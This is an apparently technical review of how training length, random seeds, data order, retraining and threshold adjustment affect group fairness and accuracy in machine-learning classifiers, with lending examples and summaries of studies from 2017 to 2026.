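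Zhang and colleagues also report a combined score, on which their criteria usually score best. It is a poor guide to the trade-off because stopping ten epochs sooner improves it as much as removing 10 points of disparity or raising accuracy by 100 points. The accuracy and disparity figures are more informative, but the researchers chose the thresholds by trial and report no repeated runs for these comparisons. The face test set had about 2,000 people in each group, so sampling error alone could move a measured gap by a point or two.

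### The 2025 re-examination

Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested how consistently private training harms fairness. They trained private models on six data sets with up to 384 combinations of settings, including lengths of 5, 10, 20 and 40 epochs. When they set ε to 5 and copied every setting except the clipping limit from the best ordinary model, private training lowered accuracy on all six data sets and widened the accuracy gap between groups on four. The equalized odds gap grew on three of the five data sets where they could measure it, and the demographic parity gap on two.

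Choosing the settings to maximize the private model's own accuracy did not reliably narrow the accuracy gap. It did so on three data sets, and brought the gap back to the level of ordinary training on only one. On Adult, COMPAS and CelebA, the more accurate private models also tended to have smaller accuracy gaps. Stopping before a private model has learned much could therefore leave it less accurate and with a larger accuracy gap.

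This agrees with Zhang and colleagues about when to stop, since their criteria also apply only once accuracy has levelled off. The two studies seem to disagree about how much disparity then varies among equally accurate models. Demelius and colleagues found that private models with similarly high accuracy had similar accuracy gaps, and they expected little benefit from choosing settings for fairness as well. Zhang and colleagues' criteria help only if equally accurate models differ widely in disparity. Both findings could be right, because the studies measured disparity differently. Demelius and colleagues averaged five training runs for each setting and plotted gaps in accuracy, whereas Zhang and colleagues followed positive decisions and true positives in one run, epoch by epoch. Averaging would remove the swings in disparity that the criteria depend on.

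Demelius and colleagues did not test the criteria because these require a public validation set, a limitation that Fioretto and colleagues noted in 2022. If the validation records are private, the choice of epoch reveals information about the people in them. *Pre-trained Perceptual Features Improve Differentially Private Image Generation* (2022) handles a similar problem by adding noise to the score used to select the best iteration and counting this step against the privacy budget. A lender could try the same with disparity, but the extra noise would make small differences between epochs harder to detect.

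How much the criteria could help also depends on the privacy level and the amount of data. *How unfair is private learning?* (2022) found that, among accurate classifiers, stricter privacy went with larger accuracy gaps. *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (2022) proved that the fairness of private models approaches that of non-private ones as the amount of data grows. For ε = 1, its guarantee becomes informative at around 100,000 records.

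### Checkpoints from 2026

Recent work on classifiers gives more reason to monitor disparity than to stop early. *Time to Fake It* (2026) followed fake-image detectors trained on one data set after another to keep up with new kinds of fakes. By the end of training, fairness on the earlier data sets had often deteriorated, and some methods designed for sequential training did worse in some cases than simply continuing to train. Stopping early would not help much here, since the detector would miss the newer fakes.

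Stopping early would not have made up for the missing fairness objective in the ordinary network of *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, because the fair versions were ahead almost from the start. Results for graph classifiers are more encouraging. Sasaki found that fairness measures generally varied more with the stopping condition than with the network design, although the smaller fairness gap from ordinary training on YAGO came with a large loss of accuracy.

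For language models, most of the new evidence comes from OLMo 3, an open family of models with public checkpoints from several stages of training. Its developers pretrained it on general text, then trained it on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that the measured proportion of bias was 17.8% after pretraining and 35.8%, 46.2% and 51.5% after the three later stages. More than half of the bias present after pretraining was of a kind that the later stages hardly changed, so stopping before them would not have removed it.

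*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) asked the same family of models to write stories about people with given jobs and education. When the prompt did not state the person's gender, each later training stage made the model more likely to write the person as female. Compared with the US workforce, the models overrepresented women except in heavily male-dominated occupations. Late training pushed Pythia towards "male" and OLMo 3 towards female characters, so later checkpoints do not always favour men.

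These comparisons differ from stopping a single run early because each stage has its own data and objective. For example, a developer who keeps the pretrained OLMo 3 skips the training that teaches it to follow instructions. Repeating the Pythia study on current models is also difficult. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examined eight checkpoints from OLMo 3's later stages and found only small changes in where the neurons associated with bias were located. This suggested that the model had largely learned these patterns during pretraining. The researchers could not check this, and they note that the latest instruction-trained models do not come with public pretraining checkpoints.

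### Cause and timing

Developers can use saved checkpoints to answer some questions about cause. If a gap is already present at step 80,000, training after that step cannot have created it. Developers can also measure the effect of stopping early in that particular run by comparing the checkpoint with the finished model.

Comparing checkpoints doesn't show why the gap changed. Between step 80,000 and the end of training, Pythia trained on more text, made smaller weight updates and became better at predicting words, and any of these could have caused the change. The proxy may also have been one of the slower features to learn. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on training dynamics, makes a related criticism of fairness research, that measuring bias after training does not show a developer which change to the data would produce a fairer model. It adds that open model families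 allow stricter tests, but that research on gender bias has yet to build on them.

One such test would restart Pythia from a checkpoint before the split and train it on the remaining text in a different order. If the split moved, the order of the text would be a likely cause. Another test would hold the step size constant. A developer who wants to use the result would also need a run planned to end at step 80,000. Training schedules usually reduce the step size towards the end, so a checkpoint taken partway through can differ from a model whose schedule ends there, and the finished model might already have the gap.

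## Repeated runs and the size of the noise

Many of the differences in disparity reported so far are only a few percentage points, and some come from a single run. A difference this small may reflect something lasting that the model has learned, but it may also come from the last few batches before the checkpoint or from the particular people in the validation set. In either of those last two cases, it would probably not reappear if the lender trained and tested the model again.

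### Sampling error in a measured gap

Take a validation set with 1,000 repaying borrowers from group A and 200 from group B, and a classifier that approves about 80% of each. The standard error of the equal opportunity gap, meaning its typical distance from the gap in the whole population, is

√(0.8 × 0.2/1,000 + 0.8 × 0.2/200) = 3.1 percentage points

A measured gap of 5 points is therefore compatible with a true gap of about −1 to 11 points. Most of the error comes from the smaller group, so unlimited data on group A would only reduce the standard error to 2.8 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take nearly ten times as many people in each group.

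Two checkpoints tested on the same people share much of this error, so the lender can measure the change between them more precisely. Suppose that from one epoch to the next the classifier approves 13 of B's repaying borrowers whom it had refused, refuses 7 whom it had approved, and changes no decisions in A. B's approval rate rises by 3 points, with a standard error of about 2.2. The decisions for these 20 people did change, but the two checkpoints might still have the same gap among new borrowers.

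### The smallest of 50 measured gaps

Choosing the checkpoint with the smallest measured gap makes the problem worse, because it favours checkpoints whose measurement errors make the gap look smaller. If 50 checkpoints all have a true gap of 15 points and the measurement errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will be about 8 points, and the lender would seem to have halved the gap even though it hasn't changed. (The lowest of 50 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard deviations below the mean.)

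If the true gaps also vary between checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 2 points, choosing the checkpoint with the smallest measured gap lowers the true gap somewhat. The chosen checkpoint has an average measured gap of 6.7 points and an average true gap of 12.6. Of the apparent improvement of 8.3 points, 2.4 points, or 29%, are real. This is also the share of the variance in measured gaps that comes from differences in the true gaps, 2²/(2² + 3.1²).

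These figures are too pessimistic when a single validation set is used, because the errors are then correlated. With a correlation of 0.8 and no true differences, the smallest measured gap would be about 3 points too low instead of 7.

On a separate test set, the chosen checkpoint's gap will average 12.6 points rather than 6.7, which reveals the bias. The gap measured on a single test set of the same size still has a standard error of 3.1 points, so it can be misleading. If a lender measured all 50 checkpoints on the test set and kept the best, the bias would return.

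### The order of the training data

Even with unlimited validation data, disparity would differ between runs because training involves random choices. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, separated two of these choices, the network's initial parameter values and the order of the training cases, which the algorithm reshuffles every epoch. They kept the split between training and test data fixed.

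Their main task was to predict which of 195,665 Californians earned more than $50,000, with men and women as the groups. They trained a network with one hidden layer for 300 epochs without a fairness penalty, and measured disparity as the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. In one set of 50 runs they changed both the initial parameters and the order of the training data, in another only the initial parameters, and in a third only the order. Changing only the order spread the final disparities as widely as changing both, while changing only the initial parameters produced a much narrower spread.

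They also tracked disparity from epoch 100 to epoch 300 and calculated its correlation between runs. A correlation of 1 would mean that disparity rose and fell at the same epochs in every run.

| Task | Same order, different initial parameters | Same initial parameters, different orders |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Employment | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Smiling, in CelebA photographs | 0.92 | 0.01 |
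| Income, with 30% dropout | 0.80 | 0.13 |

Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, weakened the pattern somewhat. The results for demographic parity and equal opportunity were almost the same as those for the main measure.

Accuracy had settled by epoch 100, but disparity kept swinging, even in a run of 3,000 epochs. Networks trained with larger batches or a smaller learning rate, which might be expected to reduce the swings, did not reach the same F1 score. The swings come mostly from small groups. After epoch 100, the network was almost twice as likely to change its decision at least once for a high-earning woman as for someone in any other group defined by sex and income.

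Ganesh and colleagues were surprised by how quickly the order of the training data takes effect. They took 1,000 checkpoints from 50 runs and trained them all further on the same sequence of batches. Within one epoch, the checkpoints' disparities had moved close together, whatever their earlier training. They all moved towards low disparity if the sequence came from the end of an epoch with low disparity on the validation set, and towards high disparity if it came from the end of one with high disparity. This is good evidence that the swings in disparity are more than sampling error, since the same batches had the same effect on many different models.

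The order of the training data can also be chosen deliberately. When the researchers put equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women in the final batches, one epoch of training made an ordinary network about as fair as established fair learners. Disparity rose when the women in those batches included three times as many low earners as high earners. Both cases used the same training data in a different order.

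### What this means for keeping the fairest epoch

If the latest batches largely determine disparity, the epochs of one run should resemble the final epochs of many runs, because every epoch uses a fresh random order of the data. Ganesh and colleagues compared 200 runs with epochs 100 to 300 of a single run. For any level of disparity, the share of models below it differed by at most 7 percentage points between the two groups, and a statistical test detected no difference (p = 0.71). The last 50 epochs of one run also offered about as good a choice of models as the final epochs of 50 runs, and took a fiftieth of the computation.

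Keeping the fairest epoch after accuracy has settled is therefore a way to choose among random variants of one model with little computation. It can reduce disparity with little loss of accuracy, which moves the lender to a better trade-off curve. However, if epoch 173 happens to be the fairest in one run, there is no particular reason to expect epoch 173 to be fair in a run with a different data order. A lender who updated the model on new data every month would have to search again each time, because one more epoch could undo the gain.

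The size of the gain is also uncertain. The researchers scored their best checkpoints on the same test cases they used to choose them, so the lowest disparities are partly due to luck. The test set has about 39,000 people, so this selection bias should be smaller than in the lending example.

### Later evidence on data order

The closest thing to a replication is a speech recognition study, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026). It adapted a pretrained speech model on 460 hours of recordings, using six random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices). For Black speakers, the group with the highest error, the share of words the model got wrong varied by 4.68 points across the six runs, while the usual 95% interval for sampling error was only 1.76 points wide.

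They also separated sampling noise from variation between seeds. Enlarging a set of accented recordings from 2,333 to 8,998 made the sampling interval for disparity nine times narrower but left the variation between seeds almost unchanged. More test data gives a more precise measurement of one model but doesn't help predict how the next run will turn out.

Every run started from the same parameters, so the seed could affect only the order of the training data and dropout. With dropout switched off, 78% of the variation in the ethnicity gap remained. This fits the earlier finding about order, though small differences in how the hardware adds numbers may also have contributed. Training for three epochs instead of one increased the variation by 20%.

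Ginjala and colleagues found that the seed explained more of the variation than how heavily the model compresses the audio for some gaps but not others. The seed explained 85% of the variation in the ethnicity gap and compression explained 8%, but compression explained about 90% of the variation in the age and sex gaps. With 960 hours of more varied recordings, the seed mattered more than compression in 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23.

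They suggest treating a difference between two single runs as meaningful only if it is more than 2.77 times the standard deviation between seeds. The factor is 1.96 × √2 because both runs vary. If a lender's disparity had a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, single runs of two models would have to differ by more than about 5.5 points for the difference to count as meaningful.

Other studies also suggest that training noise is large. In image classification, *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) found that the seed affected group fairness more than the choice of training settings did, and that the variation was larger for intersectional groups. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between runs on a 1,000-question test was roughly twice the sampling error, though it measured overall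 scores, not gaps.

Data order may not always be the main source of variation. When *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the loss of small language models, initial parameters and data order contributed about equally to the variation. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, data order was the smallest of three sources of noise. Both studies measured overall quality, so they do not contradict the result for group gaps. But where initial parameters matter, the epochs of one run will understate the variation between runs, because they all share the same starting point. *Signal and Noise* (2025) nevertheless proposes using the variation among a run's final checkpoints to measure noise in language models, since retraining a large model many times takes too much compute.

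### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Retraining a small model takes little compute, and US law gives lenders a reason to do it. A lender whose decisions disadvantage a protected group can be liable if a less discriminatory alternative would have served its business equally well. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, first released in December 2025, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) asked how long a lender should keep searching for such an alternative.

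Researchers trained logistic regressions, random forests and boosted trees on census and mortgage data, with 5,000 models for each of 45 samples of 3,000 people. Each model used a different random part of its sample. Disparity, the gap in positive decisions between White people and everyone else, often differed by about 20% between the models with the most and the least. Accuracy almost always varied by less than 5%.

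Those are extremes among a huge number of models, and a realistic search would gain less. The standard deviation of disparity was between 1.0 and 2.1 points in eight of the nine combinations of method and data, and 5.2 points for random forests on mortgages. If disparity followed a bell curve and the lender could measure it exactly, the best of 60 models would have a disparity about 2.3 standard deviations below average, which is 2 to 5 points lower in most cases and 12 points lower for random forests on mortgages.

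Their stopping rule decides when to stop training new models. It is not early stopping, since every model in the search finishes its training. After each model, the lender calculates an upper limit on the expected gain from one more:

limit = lowest disparity so far × [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))]

where t is the number of models trained, from the second onwards, and δ is the acceptable probability that the limit fails at some point. The part in square brackets limits the chance that the next model will be better. The lowest disparity so far limits how much better it could be, because disparity cannot fall below zero. With δ = 5% and a lowest disparity of 10 points, the rule gives these values:

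| Models trained | Limit on the chance of a better model | Limit on the expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 4.4 points |
| 60 | 11.3% | 1.1 points |
| 160 | 4.9% | 0.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.1 points |

The lender stops searching when the limit falls below the cost of training a model divided by the value of removing one point of disparity. If a model costs $100 and the lender values each point at $200, the threshold is half a point and the search ends after about 160 models. The chance that the last of 61 random models is the best is 1.6%. The limit is much higher because it has to hold whenever the lender stops, even after an unlucky start.

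In the experiments, the true gain from training another model had fallen to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, so the rule often ran for tens of models longer than necessary. Hays and colleagues estimate that each model cost about $0.00004 to train, so the extra models cost almost nothing. They expect models trained on the much larger data sets that lenders use to vary less and cost more.

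### Whether the gain survives on new people

The guarantee must also allow for measurement error, because the lender sees only measured disparities. The proof assumes that the bias from picking the lowest measured disparity does not shrink as the search goes on. In tests with finite data, the limit failed in 38% of random forest searches on the employment data, against a target of 5%, but it never failed for the three standard methods on the mortgage data. Hays and colleagues attribute the failures to how they simulated the population, and expect the assumption to hold in practice.

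Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, checked the gain itself on a separate test set. They generated 100 variants of a model, chose the one with the lowest disparity on evaluation data, and compared its test results with the average of the 100. These are the results on Adult:

| Model | What varied | Change in disparity | Change in accuracy | How often the choice was also the best on test data |
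|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 points | −1.1 points | 73% |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 points | −1.9 points | 64% |
| Random forest | Seed | −0.6 points | +1.3 points | 30% |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 points | +1.2 points | 37% |

All four reductions in disparity were statistically significant. No reduction was significant on German Credit, a much smaller data set where disparity was already low. On that data set, the chosen model was the best on test data in at most 1.8% of trials, about the rate expected from picking one of the 100 at random. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts should be careful about punishing a firm for having rejected a model that later proves less discriminatory, since a firm that searches honestly will often reject such a model.

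### Why retraining may gain more than stopping early

Epochs from the same run share their training data, input features and initial parameters. A lender who retrains can change all of these, so the resulting models can differ more. A wider spread puts the best model further from the average and reduces the share of the apparent gain that comes from measurement error. In the example with 50 checkpoints, increasing the standard deviation of the true gaps from 2 to 4 points raises the real improvement from 2.4 to 7.1 points.

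Retraining also avoids the accuracy loss from stopping before the model has finished learning, and it works for models such as decision trees, which have no epochs to choose from.

Changing only the seed may not be enough. Ganesh and colleagues found that extra runs produced fair networks no better than extra epochs did, and in the random forests on Adult, a new seed reduced disparity less than a new training sample did. None of these studies compares retraining on new samples with choosing among the epochs of one run on the same data, so the size of retraining's advantage is unknown. For a large network, where each run takes a lot of compute, saved checkpoints may be the only practical choice.

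### Allowing for uncertainty when choosing a model

If a lender must keep the gap below 10 points and the standard error is 3.1 points, a checkpoint chosen in advance would have to measure 4.9 points or less, not just 9, to give 95% confidence that the true gap is within the limit.

Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, extend this idea to the whole training procedure with a nested bootstrap. A bootstrap imitates collecting new data by drawing cases at random, with replacement, from the existing data. Their version has two levels:

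1. Draw a bootstrap sample of all the data and split it into training and validation sets.
2. Draw many bootstrap samples of that training set, train a fair model on each, and record its disparity and accuracy on the validation set.
3. Repeat with a new sample of all the data.

Repeated runs with the same settings can produce a range of disparities. The researchers measured unfairness as the share of a model's explanatory power that comes from race, sex and age, and trained models to meet a target for that share. The resulting shares were centred close to the target, but some were above it. The researchers therefore recommend setting the target below the legal or policy limit, by a margin that depends on the data.

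On COMPAS, the uncertainty was so large that models with targets of 0.2 and 0.5 were hard to tell apart, but on records of 20,800 law students, even models with neighbouring targets could be distinguished. A lender could apply the same procedure to a stopping rule by repeating the training and the choice of checkpoint on every sample. Using the 100 outer and 20 inner samples from some of Panero and colleagues' simulations would require 2,000 training runs, which is easy for a logistic regression but impractical for a large network.

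### Penalising only gaps that exceed the noise

Noise also affects the fairness penalty during training. If a group has few members, much of its measured gap may be chance, and a penalty makes the model less accurate in order to remove it. SAFER, the method in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), penalises approximately

the larger of 0 and (measured gap − 1.96 × standard error)

for each group compared with everyone else. With a standard error of 3.1 points, a gap of 5 points adds almost nothing to the penalty, while a gap of 15 counts as 8.9. The algorithm treats the standard error as fixed within each step, so the model cannot reduce the penalty by making its own gaps look more uncertain. A small extra term keeps some pressure on gaps near the threshold.

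The researchers compared test cross-entropy (lower is better) once each method had at least halved the statistically certain part of the equal opportunity gaps. SAFER scored 0.383 on Adult and 0.625 on COMPAS, while an ordinary penalty on squared gaps scored 0.411 and 0.634. The comparison somewhat favours SAFER because its penalty closely resembles the measure of fairness.

Ignoring insignificant gaps explains only part of this. Removing the significance threshold made no difference on COMPAS, and on Adult it did harm only with large penalty weights. The threshold helped most clearly on German Credit, where almost no gap was statistically significant. With λ = 20, SAFER's cross-entropy there was about 0.53, as in ordinary training. Without the threshold, it rose to about 0.69, no better than giving everyone a probability of 50%.

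SAFER may leave real discrimination against small groups uncorrected. In the Adult experiment, the average intersectional group had about five high earners in the training data. If the classifier recognised 80% of high earners overall, a group of that size would need a gap of about 35 percentage points before SAFER's main penalty took full effect.

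## Benchmarks and field data on the alternatives to stopping early

A lender who finds no acceptable checkpoint in a training run can retrain with other penalty weights, adjust the finished model's cut-offs for each group, or train one model that covers many trade-offs. These options differ in how much computation they take, what the lender must know about each applicant, and whether the lender can change the trade-off later, for instance when a regulator tightens a limit.

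### The price of ten trade-offs

Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, timed several of these controls on the CelebA photographs. Two of their comparison methods, EPO and FairBiNN, train a new network for every trade-off. One run took 76 minutes with EPO and 37 with FairBiNN, so a ten-point curve would take about 13 hours with EPO and 6 with FairBiNN. An ordinary network took 30 minutes to train, and computing new group cut-offs for it took 0.05 seconds. YOTO ("You Only Train Once"), the single network of Taufiq and colleagues that takes λ as an extra input, also took 30 minutes to train.

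| Control | Time for ten points on CelebA | Changing the point after deployment | Group needed for each decision | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved checkpoints | About 30 minutes (estimate) | Load another checkpoint, if one suits | No | None |
| Retraining for each point | 6 to 13 hours | Retrain, or load another finished model | Not necessarily | A hard limit can hold on the training data |
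| Group cut-offs | 30 minutes | Recompute the cut-offs | Yes | Lowest possible error if the scores are the true probabilities |
| One network with λ as an input | 30 minutes | Change the input | Not necessarily | None for a given λ |

The times exclude tuning, and the estimate for checkpoints assumes one ordinary training run. All four controls require knowing group membership for at least some of the training or validation data.

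Retraining can also waste many runs. *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning* (Liu and Vicente, 2020) drew a curve for the Adult census data by training classifiers under evenly spaced disparity limits, and 70–80% of the resulting models were dominated. At that rate, getting ten undominated models would take about 33 to 50 runs.

Their own method produces a set of models in one run. It starts with five random models and updates each several times, using random batches of data and a direction that combines the gradients of the loss and the disparity. The updates produce different models because the batches differ. The algorithm then discards the dominated models and repeats the process with the rest, until it has more than 1,500 models or has taken 1,000 steps along any one path. This resembles saving checkpoints, except that the search is designed to produce a range of trade-offs.

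YOTO is a single model, but according to Sakata and Fukuchi, earlier work found that such a network must be about twice as wide to match networks trained separately for each setting. The lender also has to search for the λ that gives the desired disparity.

What retraining guarantees depends on how the lender states the fairness requirement. Training with a fixed λ doesn't guarantee any particular disparity. In *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification*, Günlük and Lawless (2021) instead set an explicit limit on the equal opportunity or equalized odds gap while building classifiers from short if-then rules. They note that methods that replace the gap with a smoother substitute had proved less fair on new data. Even an exact limit is guaranteed only on the training data, and cut-offs chosen on a validation set are guaranteed to meet the limit only on that set.

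### Training a network for later adjustment

Threshold adjustment usually takes a model's scores as given. Sakata and Fukuchi's Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB) instead trains the network to prepare it for the adjustment. It then applies FairBayes, a procedure by Zeng and colleagues that estimates the best thresholds for demographic parity from each group's share of the data and the model's scores.

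GFB divides the network into a part that builds features and a part that turns those features into a score. The training problem has two levels:

- At the lower level, the scoring part minimises the ordinary prediction loss for whatever features it receives.
- At the upper level, the feature part minimises (1 − w) × distance + w × prediction loss, given that the scoring part will respond in this way.

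The weight w sets how much prediction counts. The distance term covers only people whose scores fall between the ordinary cut-off of 0.5 and their group's cut-off under exact parity. For each of them, it measures the distance from their score to the parity cut-off in log-odds.

This term comes from the same calculation as the group cut-offs. When a lender relaxes exact parity, some people get back the decision that matches their more likely label. Each change avoids |2η − 1| expected mistakes, where η is the person's probability of a positive label. Relaxing parity therefore recovers more accuracy per person if people cluster near a parity cut-off of 0.6 than if they cluster near 0.5.

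But this doesn't guarantee a better curve. In the earlier example with evenly spread probabilities, exact parity meant refusing 100 people in group 1, of whom 55 would have repaid. If, with new features, the 100 people refused had η = 0.6 instead, 60 of them would repay. Approving them would cause 40 mistakes instead of 45, but refusing them would cause 60 instead of 55. The model would be more accurate without the fairness requirement and less accurate at exact parity. The prediction loss has to prevent or outweigh that drop in accuracy, so the case for GFB rests on the experiments.

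Training is difficult because the parity cut-off depends on the scores, which change at every step, and because approval rates jump when someone's score crosses a cut-off. Sakata and Fukuchi replace the jumps with smooth curves and derive how the cut-off changes with the scores. Their algorithm updates both the feature part and the scoring part of the network at each step, instead of fully retraining the scoring part for every change in the features.

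### Hypervolume

Sakata and Fukuchi compared whole curves using hypervolume, which is an area when there are two measures. Each model covers the rectangle between itself and a reference point that is bad on both measures. The hypervolume is the total area of these rectangles, counting overlaps once, so larger is better.

With a reference point at 30% error and 40 points of disparity, model P from the first section covers 16 × 8 = 128 units, because its error is 14% and its disparity is 32 points. Model S covers 8 × 36 = 288 units. Their rectangles overlap by 64 units, so together they have a hypervolume of 128 + 288 − 64 = 352. Adding model Q raises it to 388, and adding model R changes nothing because Q dominates R.

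A method can have a high hypervolume even if some of its settings produce bad models, because those models add no area. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore also report an inverted hypervolume, measured from a reference point that is good on both measures, where smaller is better. Bad models increase it, but useful models can too. With the reference point at zero error and zero disparity, adding Q to P and S increases the inverted hypervolume from 480 to 560, even though neither P nor S dominates Q. A method that offers a wider range of trade-offs can therefore have a worse inverted hypervolume.

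### Accuracy and run times of GFB

The experiments used two photograph datasets and two tabular datasets, with demographic parity as the fairness measure. The task on CelebA was to predict whether a person had been labelled attractive. On UTKFace, which has over 20,000 face photographs, it was to predict whether the person was at least 30. The groups were men and women, except on COMPAS, where they were Caucasian defendants and all other defendants. Each method produced ten trade-offs in each of five runs. The table gives average hypervolume, followed by inverted hypervolume. The values are rescaled, so they are comparable only within a row.

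| Data set | EPO | FairBiNN | YOTO | FairBayes | GFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.77 / 0.46 | 0.69 / 0.38 | 0.61 / 0.32 | 0.73 / 0.26 | 0.82 / 0.23 |
| UTKFace | 0.85 / 0.44 | 0.89 / 0.26 | 0.75 / 0.16 | 0.82 / 0.16 | 0.86 / 0.10 |
| Adult | 0.72 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.35 | 0.65 / 0.43 | 0.79 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.25 |
| COMPAS | 0.82 / 0.22 | 0.84 / 0.22 | 0.64 / 0.37 | 0.76 / 0.17 | 0.82 / 0.14 |

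GFB had a higher average hypervolume than ordinary threshold adjustment on all four data sets. The advantage was large and consistent on CelebA. On COMPAS, the median difference between paired runs was only 0.002, so a few runs account for most of the average gain of 0.057. FairBiNN had a higher hypervolume than GFB on UTKFace and COMPAS, but GFB had the lowest inverted hypervolume on all four data sets.

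Training GFB took 1.2 to 1.7 times as long as training FairBayes across the data sets, and 50 minutes on CelebA. Changing the trade-off after training was equally fast with both methods. GFB handles only two groups and two labels so far, and does not cover equalized odds.

The choice of checkpoint affected these results. For GFB and FairBayes, Sakata and Fukuchi computed a validation curve with 50 disparity limits and kept the model with the largest hypervolume across epochs and settings. The epoch therefore helped determine the curve, and the cut-offs determined the point on it. Sakata and Fukuchi selected the EPO and YOTO models by validation loss instead, which gave GFB and FairBayes some advantage because the comparison was scored by hypervolume.

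### Eleven thousand models and one set of cut-offs

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, had earlier asked whether the more complicated methods improved on threshold adjustment. They suspected that previous comparisons were unfair because researchers usually made threshold adjustment remove the whole gap while allowing other methods to leave some of it, and because the methods often started from models of different quality.

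To deal with the first problem, they chose the cut-offs with a linear programme that accepts any limit on the equalized odds gap. For the second, they introduced "unprocessing", which takes a fair model and gives each group the cut-off that minimises error, ignoring fairness. Suppose unprocessing lowers a fair learner's error from 22% to 17%. If an ordinary model has an error of 14%, the ordinary model's scores are probably better, and the fair learner only looked competitive because it was at a different point on its accuracy-fairness curve.

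For each of 11 evaluations on six data sets, Cruz and Hardt trained 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, each with 50 random choices of settings. Five data sets came from the American Community Survey, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million people each, and the sixth was a medical survey, MEPS. For each evaluation, they picked the model with the highest validation accuracy after unprocessing, regardless of its fairness, and computed cut-offs for a range of fairness limits.

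On test data, that one model with different cut-offs matched or beat all 1,000 models in each evaluation, within the 95% confidence intervals. It was also much faster to adjust. Solving for the cut-offs usually took a few seconds, whereas the method of Agarwal and colleagues took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) reports similarly short times for its adjustment step, from a tenth of a second on COMPAS to about a minute and a half for five groups and five labels.

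The evidence for this result is strong on large tabular datasets and much weaker elsewhere. Cruz and Hardt tested no images or text, and the confidence intervals on MEPS were wide. When they repeated the survey experiments with only the two largest racial groups, the most accurate model already had a gap below 10 points on four of the five tasks, which left little gap for any method to reduce. On three of the five main survey tasks, the most accurate model came from a fairness method, so the recommendation is to start from the best scores available, whichever method produced them.

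### An example where cut-offs fail completely

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) proved in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* that correcting a finished model can be far from optimal. Their example can be told as a lending problem in which half the applicants will repay. Group membership predicts the outcome correctly for 95% of applicants, and a payment record does so for 90% in each group. The most accurate classifier approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, with an error of 5%.

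This classifier violates equalized odds as badly as possible. If the lender keeps only the yes-or-no decisions, it can equalise the error rates only by ignoring those decisions, because everyone in a group has the same one. This gives an error of 50%. A classifier that used the payment record alone would have satisfied equalized odds with an error of 10%.

The problem disappears if the lender keeps the probabilities.

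| | Good payment record | Bad payment record |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 99.4% | 67.9% |
| Group 0 | 32.1% | 0.6% |

A cut-off of 80% in group 1 and 20% in group 0 approves exactly the people with good payment records, so threshold adjustment has found the best fair classifier. Hardt and colleagues had proved that correcting scores afterwards is optimal, or nearly so, when the scores equal the true probabilities or are close to them, and Woodworth and colleagues acknowledge this. Cruz and Hardt suggest that boosted trees trained on large tables produce scores that are close enough, which would explain why they found no counterexample among 11,000 models.

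A second example from Woodworth and colleagues, more relevant to early stopping, restricts the model to a single feature or limits the total size of its weights. Such a model relies entirely on group membership, the more predictive feature, so even if it produces scores, no cut-off can recover the payment record. A network that learns a proxy for the group first would have much the same problem if training stopped too soon. A network trained for too long can instead memorise its labels and lose the borderline scores. The stopping time can therefore matter a great deal to a lender who plans to control disparity only through cut-offs.

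### Tests of threshold adjustment since 2023

The GFB experiments give mixed support to Cruz and Hardt. On Adult, ordinary threshold adjustment had a higher hypervolume than EPO, FairBiNN and YOTO. On COMPAS, a small data set, and on the UTKFace photographs, it did worse than EPO and FairBiNN. On CelebA, it did worse than EPO. This is roughly what we would expect if threshold adjustment works best when the scores are close to the true probabilities. However, the two studies used different fairness measures, so the GFB experiments do not directly test Cruz and Hardt's findings.

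*Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared methods on artificial records generated with differential privacy. Adjustments after training were the most reliable and consistently reduced group disparities the most. One of the three adjustments, which is also designed to keep the scores calibrated, was much more variable than the other two.

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) found further problems with threshold adjustment. Narla applied a standard tool from the Fairlearn software to 21 combinations of model and task, in areas such as lending, criminal justice and education. The demographic parity gap shrank in nine of the 14 combinations where it began above 20 points. Of the four that began below 5 points, three ended with a larger gap, although the increase was only 0.1 to 2.2 points.

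Very small groups caused four of the five failures among the large gaps. The COMPAS test set, for example, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the tool's score depended on the most extreme groups. When Narla counted only groups with at least 30 people, the gap shrank in all four cases.

The fifth failure was a random forest that predicted students' results. It had memorised its training data, and the tool chose the cut-offs on those same data. The gap on new students rose from 23.5 to 36.3 points. With cut-offs chosen on held-out students, it fell to 0.7 points. The mistake is easy to avoid, but Narla notes that in Fairlearn's own examples the cut-offs are chosen on the training data.

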